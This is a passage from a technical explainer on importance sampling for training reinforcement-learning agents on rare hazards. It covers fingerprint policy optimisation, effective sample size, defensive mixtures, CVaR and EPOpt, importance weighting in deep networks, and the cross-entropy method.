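The table also shows a problem with minimising variance, because the lowest-variance proposal puts only 1% of the samples in the first situation, where the agent almost always crashes and has the most to gain. The gradient estimate is precise, but it mostly describes how to improve in situations the agent already handles better.

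### Choosing the distribution for the next update

Ciosek and Whiteson's OFFER method is designed to keep gradient variance low. It gradually shifts the proposal distribution based on the trials seen so far, and applies importance weights to the resulting gradients. The operator doesn't have to specify in advance which conditions are hazardous.

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that the distribution with the least noisy gradient may not help the policy learn most. They add that OFFER needs a full model of the environment's transitions to calculate its weights, and that the weights can become unstable if the altered condition affects anything after the initial state. However, no such model is needed when the simulator changes only a context that it draws once per episode, because the transition probabilities cancel.

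Their alternative, fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO), chooses the training distribution by asking how good the policy will be after the next update. In each round, FPO

1. draws contexts from an altered distribution and runs the current policy in them,
2. updates the policy with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, without importance weights,
3. estimates the new policy's expected return under the natural distribution, and
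4. uses the results so far to choose the next altered distribution.

The fourth step uses Bayesian optimisation, which tunes settings that take a lot of computation to test. It fits a statistical model to past results and picks the setting that looks most promising, with some allowance for uncertainty. The model has to take the current policy into account, but the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, far too many for the model to handle. Paul and colleagues therefore summarise the policy with a "fingerprint", a simple Gaussian approximation of either the states it visits or the actions it takes.

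Because FPO doesn't weight the gradient, each update is biased towards the altered distribution. FPO uses the natural probabilities in the third step, when it scores the distribution that produced the update. It runs the new policy across the possible contexts and weights each return by the context's natural probability, so a distribution that produced a harmful update gets a low score. This scoring takes extra simulation in every round and is only practical when a few numbers describe the context.

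Paul and colleagues compared the methods over ten random starts on three tasks. In the simplest task, an agent received more reward the closer it walked to a cliff, whose position varied, and a penalty of 5,000 if it fell. FPO reached a higher expected return than every other method they tried.

In the second task, a simulated two-legged robot had to run at speed 2 in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the target was 4, with a large bonus for reaching it. Robots trained with OFFER or ordinary policy gradients learned to ignore the bonus. The robot trained with FPO learned to pursue it, and FPO set the probability of the higher target to 0.5 at first and about 0.6 later. OFFER may have failed because the gradient carries little information about the bonus until the robot can run fast enough to earn it, much as in the first row of the table. This is the only task in the comparison with a result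 for OFFER, because Paul and colleagues couldn't run it on the other two.

Another baseline calculated the gradient separately for each target speed and weighted the results by their natural probabilities. This removes all the noise from the random choice of target, yet it did far worse than FPO. Reducing that noise, which is what importance weights are for, was therefore not enough on this task.

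The third task used a four-legged robot that had a 5% chance of damage when it moved faster than speed 2. This hazard depends on the agent's behaviour, so it wouldn't meet REASA's conditions. Ordinary training improved for about 750 iterations and then got much worse, as the robot learned to run fast without seeing enough damage to learn that the speed wasn't worth the risk. FPO avoided this decline by setting the chance of damage to about 50%. But choosing the probability at random in each iteration eventually worked as well, and so did fixing it at any of five values from 0.3 to 0.7. On this task, FPO's adaptive choice sped up early learning but didn't lead to a better final policy.

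## Why do importance weights become unstable, and what limits them?

Paul and colleagues objected that OFFER's importance weights are unstable. The instability arises because a few episodes can carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate then depends on whether those episodes happened to occur.

### Variance and effective sample size

Over n independent episodes, the variance derived earlier for one weighted sample becomes

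(E_q[w²f²] − μ²) / n

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, rewrites the first term as E_p[w f²], an average over the natural distribution. The variance is therefore large when the simulator rarely draws conditions that matter under p, because those conditions then have large weights.

The effective sample size is the number of unweighted samples that would give about the same precision as the weighted set. Suppose that every loss has the same variance σ², whatever its weight. The self-normalised average then has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of m samples has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

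effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² ≈ n / E_q[w²]

The approximation holds for large n because the weights average to 1.

Consider an episode of 100 steps in which a gust of wind has natural probability 0.01 at each step, and suppose that the simulator raises this to 0.1. A step with a gust has weight 0.1 and a step without one has weight 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. The mean squared weight of a single step is

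0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 1.1² = 1.09

which is harmless. But the steps are independent, so their mean squares multiply, and over 100 steps 1.09¹⁰⁰ is about 5,500. A run of 10,000 episodes is therefore worth about two.

A typical simulated episode has ten gusts and a weight of about 0.0000005. The weight is about 13,800 for an episode with no gusts and 1,250 for an episode with one. Under the natural distribution, 74% of episodes have at most one gust, but only about three in 10,000 simulated episodes do.

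How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. Suppose the aircraft crashes only if it meets ten or more gusts in an episode, which has a natural probability of about 8 in 100 million. More than half of the simulated episodes then crash, and the same 10,000 episodes give the crash probability to within about 2.3%. The weights on quiet episodes don't affect this estimate because those episodes contribute zero to it. Estimating a policy gradient also requires the quiet episodes, however, and the simulation provides almost no information about them.

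*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives an example of the same conflict. To estimate how often a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, Hesterberg moves the centre of the sampling distribution from 0 to 2.326. This cuts the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37, but multiplies the variance of the variable's estimated mean by 1,433.

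### Proposals with tails that are too light

The variance of the weights can even be infinite. Suppose the natural wind speed follows a standard normal distribution and the proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance s². Then E_q[w²] is the integral of p²/q, which is proportional to the integral of exp(−x² + x²/(2s²)) and is finite only if s² is greater than one half. With a narrower proposal, the weights grow so fast in the tails that their mean square is infinite, even though the two distributions have the same support. For safety, Owen recommends replacing a normal proposal with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails.

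A proposal aimed at failures can have the same problem. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, study failures that occur when a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold. The normal distribution that best matches these failures, by a measure defined below, is narrow and centred just beyond the threshold. For a threshold of 4, its mean is about 4.2 and its variance about 0.05. Its weights have infinite variance because it almost never draws values far beyond the threshold.

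Nevertheless, Beh and colleagues prove that as the threshold rises and failures become rarer, plain simulation needs a sample size that grows faster than 1/P, where P is the failure probability, whereas the narrow proposal works with any sample size that grows without limit, however slowly. The proposal's infinite variance comes from extremely rare draws, which most estimates never include. However, Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain simulation may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to converge.

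### How many samples are enough?

Variance is therefore too pessimistic a guide in some problems. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average logarithm of the weight over conditions drawn from the natural distribution p. It is zero when the sampling distribution q equals p and grows as q gives less probability to conditions that are common under p. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(D(p‖q)) samples, provided that the logarithm of the weight usually stays close to its average. The typical error is small when the sample is much larger than this, but a much smaller sample will probably give a wrong estimate for at least one simple quantity, the constant 1.

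In the gust example, the divergence is about 0.071 per step, or 7.1 over 100 steps, so the required sample size is about 1,250 episodes. The logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 2.4, so this figure is uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction. Because the divergence adds up over steps, the required sample size grows exponentially with episode length and reaches about 10³¹ episodes at 1,000 steps.

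For a failure probability, the relevant divergence is between the natural distribution restricted to failures and q. In the gust example, the required sample size is about six because the simulated crashes look much like natural ones. Beh and colleagues sharpen the result into an exact condition, which is that n must become large compared with the ratio of a naturally drawn failure's weight to the failure probability. They also show that the estimate can fail to converge even as a simulator produces more and more crashes, if those crashes are mostly of a kind that is unlikely in nature.

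### Why the warning signs can fail

An engineer rarely knows these divergences and has to judge from the recorded weights. The effective sample size computed from them can be too high because the largest weights are usually missing. For example, a batch of 10,000 gust episodes will most likely contain no episode without a gust, the kind with the largest weight. If the other kinds appear in typical numbers, the formula gives an effective sample size of about eight, while the theoretical value is about two.

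*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) points out that the formula also ignores the loss f, so it gives the same value whether we are estimating the crash probability or the average flight time. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) concludes that deriving the formula requires so many assumptions that it is hard to regard the formula as even a reasonable approximation.

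The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, a test based on it will probably declare success by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, no matter how hard the problem is. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem mainly shows that the test is flawed in principle. But they also give a practical example in which the estimated error stayed fairly small for up to a million samples while the actual error did not.

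They suggest instead measuring the largest single weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and sampling until it falls below a threshold such as 1%. In the typical gust batch just described, the largest weight holds about 20% of the total, well above that threshold. This check can fail too, because the recorded weights may all look normal when the simulator has never reached a certain kind of failure.

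### Biasing fewer steps

The most direct way to stabilize the weights is to change the simulator's probabilities at fewer steps. If only five of the 100 steps are dangerous and the simulator raises the gust rate only at those five, the mean squared weight is 1.09⁵, or about 1.5, and 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 6,500.

Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and one sample held 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than under plain simulation. Each lengthened task multiplies the mean squared weight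 by about 2.3, so the total factor is about 3,900 for ten tasks and 27 for four.

This remedy works for gradients as well as probabilities, but it requires knowing which steps are decisive, and hazards at the other steps remain as rare as before.

### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture draws a fixed share of its samples from the natural distribution. If ε is now that share, the weight is

w = p / (εp + (1 − ε)q) ≤ 1/ε

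If a tenth of the episodes are drawn from the natural distribution p and the rest from q, no weight can exceed 10. This limit holds only if the simulator selects p or q once per episode. If it selected again at every step, the limit would be 10 per step, or 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps. Every weight must also have the mixture of p and q in its denominator, whichever distribution the episode came from. Otherwise an episode from q could still have a weight of 13,800.

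The table applies this to 10,000 gust episodes.

| How the simulator draws gusts | Effective sample size | Relative error of the crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate, 0.01 | 10,000 | about 3,600% |
| Rate 0.02 in every episode | 6,000 | 175% |
| Rate 0.1 in every episode | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10% of episodes natural, the rest at 0.1 | 1,070 | 2.5% |
| 50% of episodes natural, the rest at 0.1 | 5,100 | 3.4% |

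A mixture does much better here than a small increase in the gust rate. The natural episodes cover ordinary flying, the others cover crashes, and the crash estimate loses little precision. Hesterberg generally sets the natural share, ε, between 0.1 and 0.5. He shows that for self-normalised estimates the large-sample variance is at most 1/ε times that of plain simulation.

The mixture has no similar guarantee relative to q itself, and Owen notes that it can be worse when q is already very good. Corso and colleagues found that adding samples from the natural distribution didn't improve their estimates of how often a balancing pendulum falls. They suggest that these samples contributed nothing because none of them included a failure.

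Some policy-gradient algorithms reuse trajectories from an earlier policy and weight them to match the current one. Proofs for these algorithms used to assume that the weights have bounded variance. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic because it often fails when actions are continuous, and instead uses a defensive mixture of the old and new policies. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) pools trajectories from many policies. If 100 of 1,000 trajectories come from the current policy, no weight exceeds 10. These results concern changes to the policy, but the same algebra limits the weights when the environment changes.

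### Clipping and self-normalising

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. It is easy to add to a training algorithm, and CeSoR is among the methods that use it. However, clipping biases estimates. When estimating a failure probability, it can only lower the expected estimate, because it shrinks contributions that are never negative.

Clipping the weights usually biases training towards the hazard, because the largest weights belong to the ordinary conditions that the simulator draws too rarely. If the limit is 10 in the gust example, the clipped weights average about 0.1 instead of 1. After normalisation, episodes with four or more gusts hold 19% of the total weight, although they make up only 1.8% of natural episodes. The agent therefore trains for stormier conditions than the real ones, which the designer may or may not want.

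*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adjusts the largest weights more gently than clipping does, by replacing them with values from a smooth curve fitted to those weights. In its experiments, this gave more accurate estimates of error and effective sample size than either raw or clipped weights.

Self-normalising doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights, so the effective sample size stays the same. In Hesterberg's normal example, with 40 samples from the shifted distribution, normalising cut the mean squared error for the mean from 16.4 to 0.68. For the tail probability, it made the error about sixty times larger, which was worse than plain simulation. He recommends unnormalised weights for small probabilities. Normalising can help more with a gradient, which also depends on ordinary episodes, especially when combined with a defensive mixture.

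### Weighting each reward separately

Per-decision weights include only the ratios up to the step of each reward, so in the gust example a reward at step 10 has a mean squared weight of 2.4 instead of 5,500. This introduces no bias and suits policy gradients in tasks that give rewards throughout the episode. It doesn't help with a penalty at step 100, which still needs all 100 ratios, and it doesn't help much with a failure probability that depends on the whole trajectory.

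Corso and colleagues encountered this limit when they trained a proposal by gradient steps, because each step required the weight of the full trajectory. Their alternative algorithm learns the chance of failure from each state and requires only the weights up to that state. REASA's single-step updates also shorten the product, at least when its eligibility traces don't reach far back. But both methods rely on learned values, which may be wrong. On the pendulum, Corso and colleagues' alternative was less accurate overall than their full-trajectory version.

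### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids likelihood ratios by keeping the natural probabilities and copying trajectories that move toward failure. The engineer picks a measure of danger, such as the distance between two aircraft, and a series of levels. The simulator runs a batch of episodes and saves the state of each one that crosses the first level. It then starts many new runs from those states, each with fresh randomness, and repeats the process at each later level. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that crossed each level.

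Suppose there are four levels and a tenth of the runs pass each one, so the failure probability is 0.0001. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative error is about 19% in the ideal case where every saved state at a level is equally dangerous. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 episodes for the same precision.

The method needs a simulator that can save and restart from any state, random events that occur after each branch, and a measure that rises gradually before a failure. If a child steps out without warning, the measure doesn't rise early enough for the simulator to branch beforehand. A poor measure can also cause the simulator to discard runs that would have failed later.

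Splitting is better for estimating probabilities than gradients. It could estimate a gradient by averaging over trajectories, as long as the average includes the runs that never crossed a level. But copies share their early history, so a thousand crashes may come from three or four distinct beginnings and provide little evidence about which early actions would have prevented a crash. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a related technique, resampling, which keeps importance weights but repeatedly copies runs with large weights and drops runs with small ones.

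### What a bound can certify

A limit on the weights also allows a guarantee from a finite number of simulations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a viable initial set, a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system meets its specification. Engineers often calculate such a set from a simplified model. Dietrich and colleagues test the set in a more realistic simulator to bound the probability that a start drawn from it leads to a violation.

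Their method first explores the set and fits a statistical model of where failures lie. It draws part of the test sample from that region and the share ε from the natural distribution, so the weights cannot exceed W = 1/ε. Let Z be the weight of a run that fails and zero for any other run. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample,

failure probability ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

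where Z̄ and V are the sample mean and variance of Z. The last term covers large values that the sample may have missed, which is why the bound remains valid even though it uses an estimated variance. Without a known limit W, it would have no such protection.

One test of the bound used a cruise-control system whose initial set was based on braking at 8 m/s², although the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of starts led to a collision, and the weighted bound approached this value faster than a standard bound from unweighted samples. Another test used a simulated quadrotor, with a million samples, β of one in a million and 85% of the draws natural. The weighted bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound 0.0143, compared with a true value of about 0.0137. The model of the failure region missed some failures, but this affects only the precision of the bound, because the natural draws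 still cover them.

Both failure rates are above 0.8%, far higher than the rates that make plain simulation impractical. With the quadrotor's settings, the last term alone is about 40/n, however well the proposal finds failures. Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion would therefore take at least 40 billion simulations. The certificate applies only to the tested controller, in that simulator, under the assumed natural distribution of starts. An agent still in training would need a new certificate after each change to its policy.

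## Should training correct for the oversampling?

An engineer can avoid unstable importance weights by leaving them out. The simulator still produces hazards more often than they occur naturally, but each episode counts equally in the update. The agent then learns the best policy for a world where hazards are that common, which may be the wrong policy for the world where it will be deployed.

### A shortcut with a hidden hazard

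Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The safe route always carries a penalty of 3. The shortcut carries a penalty of 1, or 100 if a hazard with natural probability 0.01 occurs. The shortcut's expected penalty is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the robot should take it.

If the simulator draws the hazard with probability 0.2, the shortcut's average cost rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8, and a learner without importance weights switches to the safe route. The weights bring the average back to 1.99 by multiplying the cost of each hazard episode by 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 and the cost of every other episode by 0.99/0.8 = 1.2375.

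| Hazard rate in the simulator | Average shortcut cost without weights | Route learned without weights | Average with weights | Standard deviation per episode with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (natural) | 1.99 | shortcut | 1.99 | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | 2.98 | shortcut | 1.99 | 6.9 |
| 0.03 | 3.97 | safe | 1.99 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | safe | 1.99 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | safe | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The simulator's hazard rate changes the training objective unless the samples are importance-weighted, in which case it affects only the noise. Without weights, the preferred route switches when the simulator's hazard rate crosses 2/99, or about 2%.

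The importance-sampling identity also works in reverse:

E_q[f] = E_p[(q/p) f]

Training without weights at a hazard rate of 0.2 has the same objective as training at the natural hazard rate with a weight of 20 on each hazard episode and about 0.81 on every other episode.

Leaving the oversampling uncorrected does no harm if the same choice is best at both the natural rate and the simulator's rate. That may be why greatly exaggerating the chance of damage didn't spoil the final policy of Paul and colleagues' four-legged robot. Running fast was probably already a bad choice at the natural rate.

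### When the agent can see the hazard

Now suppose a sign at the junction always shows whether the hazard is present. The best policy is to take the safe route if the hazard is present and the shortcut otherwise. This policy is best at any hazard rate, so the simulator can include the hazard in one episode out of five without changing what the robot should do. At the natural rate, the policy costs 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 on average.

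*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that changing how often a condition occurs leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent's observations so far fully reveal the condition and the natural and altered distributions have the same support. If the agent remains uncertain about the condition, its best action can depend on how common the condition is.

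Most real warnings are imperfect. Suppose the sign is right 90% of the time, whether or not the hazard is present. At the natural rate, the chance of a hazard is about 8% after a warning and 0.1% without one. The 2% flip point lies between these, so the robot should obey the sign, at an average cost of about 1.3. If the simulator draws the hazard at a rate of 0.2, the chance without a warning rises to 2.7%, so the uncorrected learner ignores the sign and always takes the safe route, at a cost of 3. If the sign is right 95% of the time, the chance without a warning is only 1.3% in the simulator, and the learner correctly obeys the sign.

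An operator can therefore oversample clearly visible hazards without weights and use weights for hidden ones. But the condition applies to the best possible policy, which a small network or a short training run may not reach. If the network can't represent separate responses to the two signs, it learns a compromise that depends on the hazard rate.

### Reasons to leave the weights out

The visible hazard is also a good argument against weights. Weights preserve the expected update, so the response to a hazard sign still contributes to it in proportion to the hazard's natural probability of 1%. The update is less noisy, which may allow a higher learning rate, but its average direction hardly reflects a very rare situation unless the losses there are large. Without weights, the robot practises the rare response at 20 times the natural strength, and this doesn't distort its choice of route if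 the sign is reliable.

Weights can also add noise, although they remove most of it in the shortcut example. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the shortcut's cost has a standard deviation of 39.6 per episode without weights and 1.5 with them. Added noise is a problem mainly in long episodes, as in the earlier example with gusts of wind.

A third argument for omitting the weights is that engineers often don't know the natural rate. But omitting them amounts to assuming that the natural rate equals the simulator's rate, and even a rough estimate may be better. If engineers believe that the hazard occurs between once in 1,000 trips and once in 100, every rate in this range favours the shortcut. If the range included the 2% flip point, they would have a good reason to be cautious, but they could do that by deliberately choosing a cautious rate.

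Finally, the designer may want an agent that avoids disasters even if its average performance is worse. Oversampling without weights can produce such an agent, and in some cases this training optimises a recognised measure of risk.

### When oversampling amounts to a CVaR objective

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, has a second definition in terms of altered probabilities. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it as

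CVaR_α(R) = min E_p[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E_p[ξ] = 1

Here R is the return and ξ is the factor that multiplies each outcome's natural probability. CVaR is the lowest average return possible when these probabilities can change, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely.

Uncorrected oversampling is one such change, with ξ = q/p. In the shortcut example, the hazard becomes 20 times as likely, which corresponds to α = 0.05. The worst 5% of natural shortcut trips are the 1% with a hazard and another 4% that cost 1, so their average cost is (1 × 100 + 4 × 1)/5 = 20.8. The uncorrected learner's average cost on the shortcut is also 20.8, so for this route it is minimising the average cost of the worst 5% of trips.

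The match is exact only because all the other trips cost the same. Suppose traffic raises the cost of a tenth of them to 5. The worst 5% of trips then consists of the trips with a hazard and some of the slow ones, and their average cost is 24. The uncorrected average is 21.1, because the simulator still draws slow and fast trips in their usual proportions. In general, the uncorrected average is never higher than CVaR at the corresponding α, because CVaR is the highest average cost that any permitted change to the trip probabilities can produce.

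The two objectives can also lead to different choices, because fixed oversampling makes an agent averse only to the hazards on the operator's list, while CVaR counts any bad outcome the policy can encounter. Suppose there is a third route through a tunnel, which costs 1, or 100 on the one trip in 100 when the tunnel floods. If the operator oversamples only the shortcut's hazard, the tunnel still appears to cost 1.99 on average, and the uncorrected learner takes it. A learner that minimised CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 5% of trips, would take the safe route, because the tunnel is just as risky as the shortcut.

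Oversampling at every step corresponds to a much more extreme attitude to risk. In the gust example, it makes an episode with ten gusts nearly two million times as common. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) interprets CVaR as robustness to errors in the assumed probabilities, and avoids this problem by limiting how much those probabilities can change in total along a trajectory. An imagined adversary can then make some steps much more dangerous, but can't choose the worst disturbance at every step.

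### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained agents on the worst cases without importance weights and stated the resulting CVaR objective explicitly. They wanted a policy trained in simulation to work on a robot whose physical properties engineers know only roughly. EPOpt therefore trains on many simulated robots that differ in properties such as mass and friction. In each iteration, it

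1. draws 240 simulated robots from a distribution that expresses the engineers' beliefs,
2. runs the current policy once on each,
3. keeps the fraction ε of runs with the lowest returns, and
4. updates the policy using only those runs.

With ε = 0.1, the policy learns from the worst 24 runs. Selection happens after the runs, so it adapts to the current policy's weaknesses, as CVaR requires. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained on all the runs.

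They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They measured returns across a grid of values for these properties.

| Training method | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average properties | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
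| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing to the worst 5% lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th percentile. Caution therefore reduced the mean only slightly up to a point, at least on this grid, which may give unusual robots more weight than the engineers' beliefs would.

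In another test, every simulated robot used in training had the same torso mass. The policy still worked across a broad range of other masses, but less well than a policy trained with varying mass.

EPOpt can also deal with unknown natural probabilities. It runs the policy on the target robot and uses the recorded trajectories to update the distribution of simulated robots. In a test where the initial distribution was badly wrong, 11 episodes on the target were enough for a good policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000.

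EPOpt doesn't make rare conditions more common before it selects the worst runs. If a hazard occurred in one episode out of 10,000, about 98% of EPOpt's batches would not contain it. Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR method draws dangerous contexts more often and includes importance weights in the CVaR gradient, so α still refers to the natural distribution.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to agents that adapt to new tasks. Its algorithm, RoML, oversamples tasks with low returns to match a user-chosen level α. In some experiments it also improved the average return, so training on hard cases doesn't always reduce ordinary performance.

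### A risk preference nobody chose

EPOpt's user decides how cautious the agent should be by setting ε. An engineer who omits importance weights may never have considered that question, and may have picked a hazard rate because it made training faster or the estimates less noisy. REASA's rule, for example, would set the shortcut's hazard rate at about one half, and without weights the route would appear to cost about 51. If the sampler adjusts the rate during training, the agent's objective changes too.

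Without the correction, the robot is too cautious, and its average penalty is 3 per trip instead of 1.99. Jiang and colleagues warn that a car trained mostly on hard-to-see ice may similarly drive slowly even in fair weather. They propose an algorithm called SAMPLR, which keeps the extra practice on ice but corrects the updates for the oversampling.

In the shortcut example, someone who cares about the worst 5% of trips should choose the safe route, as should anyone with an α below about one half. The uncorrected learner's choice is therefore reasonable for a cautious operator. But an operator who wants caution can specify α or a larger penalty for accidents, and then use weights to keep the sampling rate from adding more caution. Godbout and Durand give another reason to choose α before training. They construct a problem in which no single policy of a widely used type is optimal at every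 level of risk, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

### Do weights still work in large networks?

Correct weights may not be enough to restore the objective. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to classify images and pairs of sentences, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded once the networks classified all the training examples correctly. After enough training, networks with very different weights made similar predictions.

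In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog pictures from the training set and used importance weights to compensate. The networks still favoured the more common animal. If the same happened when training on hazards, an agent given correct weights could still behave as if it had been trained without them.

Weighting the examples can have little effect on the final solution when a network can fit them all, because it doesn't have to trade off errors on one against errors on another. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers when a straight boundary can separate the classes. Training with the usual loss functions converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there, because counting an example twice doesn't move that boundary.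 When no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights do affect the final solution.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the loss function instead of the network's size. Standard losses shrink exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident, which cancels the effect of any fixed weight. With losses that shrink more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy rose by up to 9% over weighted standard losses. But their theory favoured weights near the cube of the class imbalance, so the ratio p/q may no longer be the best weight even when the engineer knows it exactly.

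Byrd and Lipton found that two simpler remedies also restored part of the weights' influence: L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't. Regularisation is an awkward fix because the effective correction depends on a setting unrelated to the hazard's natural rate.

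These experiments all used classifiers, and the problem should be less serious for an agent that keeps receiving new episodes. If the shortcut's hazard is hidden, the same observation sometimes leads to a cost of 1 and sometimes to a cost of 100. A network can't predict both from the same input, so it predicts an average that depends on the importance weights. If the hazard is visible, a large network can fit both outcomes and the weights may stop having an effect, but then the best policy doesn't depend on them.

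The danger is greater when an agent trains repeatedly on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The network can use irrelevant details, such as the exact pixels in a camera image, to memorise which episodes ended badly, even if those details don't predict the hazard on a new trip. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that this could happen. When they mislabelled 5% of the training images, the network could still fit them all, and the importance weights still had little effect.

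*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction in robotics but doesn't isolate its effect. The method collects extra data in scenarios that a learned model rates as risky, then draws training batches from this data in proportion to p/q. This approximately restores the natural frequencies but can't replace ordinary scenarios that the collection left out.

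On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies failed slightly more often than the originals (2.13% compared with 1.87%, and 16.3% compared with 14.4%). Fine-tuning on randomly collected data did even worse on the second set, at 20.7%, so the focus on risky scenarios can't be the whole explanation. He et al. lowered the failure rates to 1.40% and 13.3% by using the new policy only in situations that the model rated as risky and the original policy elsewhere. They compared the full method with training on randomly collected data, and say the separate effect of the resampling remains unresolved.

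## How does the cross-entropy method find hazards?

The cross-entropy method searches for hazards by drawing samples from a proposal distribution, keeping the most dangerous ones and moving the proposal towards them. Importance weights can then correct for almost any proposal that reaches the failures. The search is useful because a crash often requires an unusual combination of gaps, speeds and driver behaviour, and nobody knows in advance which combination to make more common. REASA, by contrast, only adjusts the rate of a hazard that the operator has already specified.

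### Fitting a proposal to failures

Reuven Rubinstein presented the first version of the method in *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events* (1997). It adjusted the proposal's parameters to minimise the variance of the weighted estimate, which usually takes complicated numerical optimisation. He soon replaced the variance with a measure that is often much easier to minimise, and he applied the new method to optimisation problems in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999). *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) derives both uses, rare-event estimation and optimisation, from the same principle.

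Let S(x) score how dangerous the outcome of conditions x is, and suppose the system fails when S(x) reaches γ. The ideal proposal for estimating the failure probability μ is then

q*(x) = p(x) · 1[S(x) ≥ γ] / μ

Here 1[S(x) ≥ γ] equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Since nobody can draw from q* directly, the operator picks a family of distributions q_v that are easy to sample from, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and looks for the parameters v that bring q_v closest to q*. The cross-entropy method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

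D(q*‖q_v) = E_q*[log q*(x)] − E_q*[log q_v(x)]

Only the second term depends on v, so the smallest divergence comes from the v that maximises E_q*[log q_v(x)]. Substituting the formula for q* and dropping the constant μ turns this into

maximise E_p[1[S(x) ≥ γ] · log q_v(x)]

This is still an average over natural samples, which almost never fail. By the importance-sampling identity, the samples can come from some earlier proposal q_u instead, if each one carries its weight w = p/q_u:

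maximise Σ wᵢ log q_v(xᵢ), summed over the samples that fail

Without the weights, this would be maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution to data, applied to the failures. For many common families, including exponential distributions and normal distributions with a fixed spread, the new mean is the weighted average of the failing samples, Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The divergence is also a sensible target because the required sample size given by Chatterjee and Diaconis grows exponentially with it. But the closest proposal can still have tails that are too light. When the normal distribution's spread is free to shrink, this fit produces Beh and colleagues' narrow normal proposal.

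### The rising threshold

The first batch of samples has to come from somewhere, and if it comes from the natural distribution it will probably contain no failures to fit. De Boer and colleagues put the practical limit for fitting in a single step at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵. For rarer failures, the method starts with an easier definition of failure and tightens it in rounds:

1. Set the proposal equal to the natural distribution.
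2. Draw N samples from the proposal and score each one.
3. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the worst fraction ρ of the samples reach. If that score is beyond γ, use γ.
4. Refit the proposal to the samples that reach the threshold, counting each by its importance weight.
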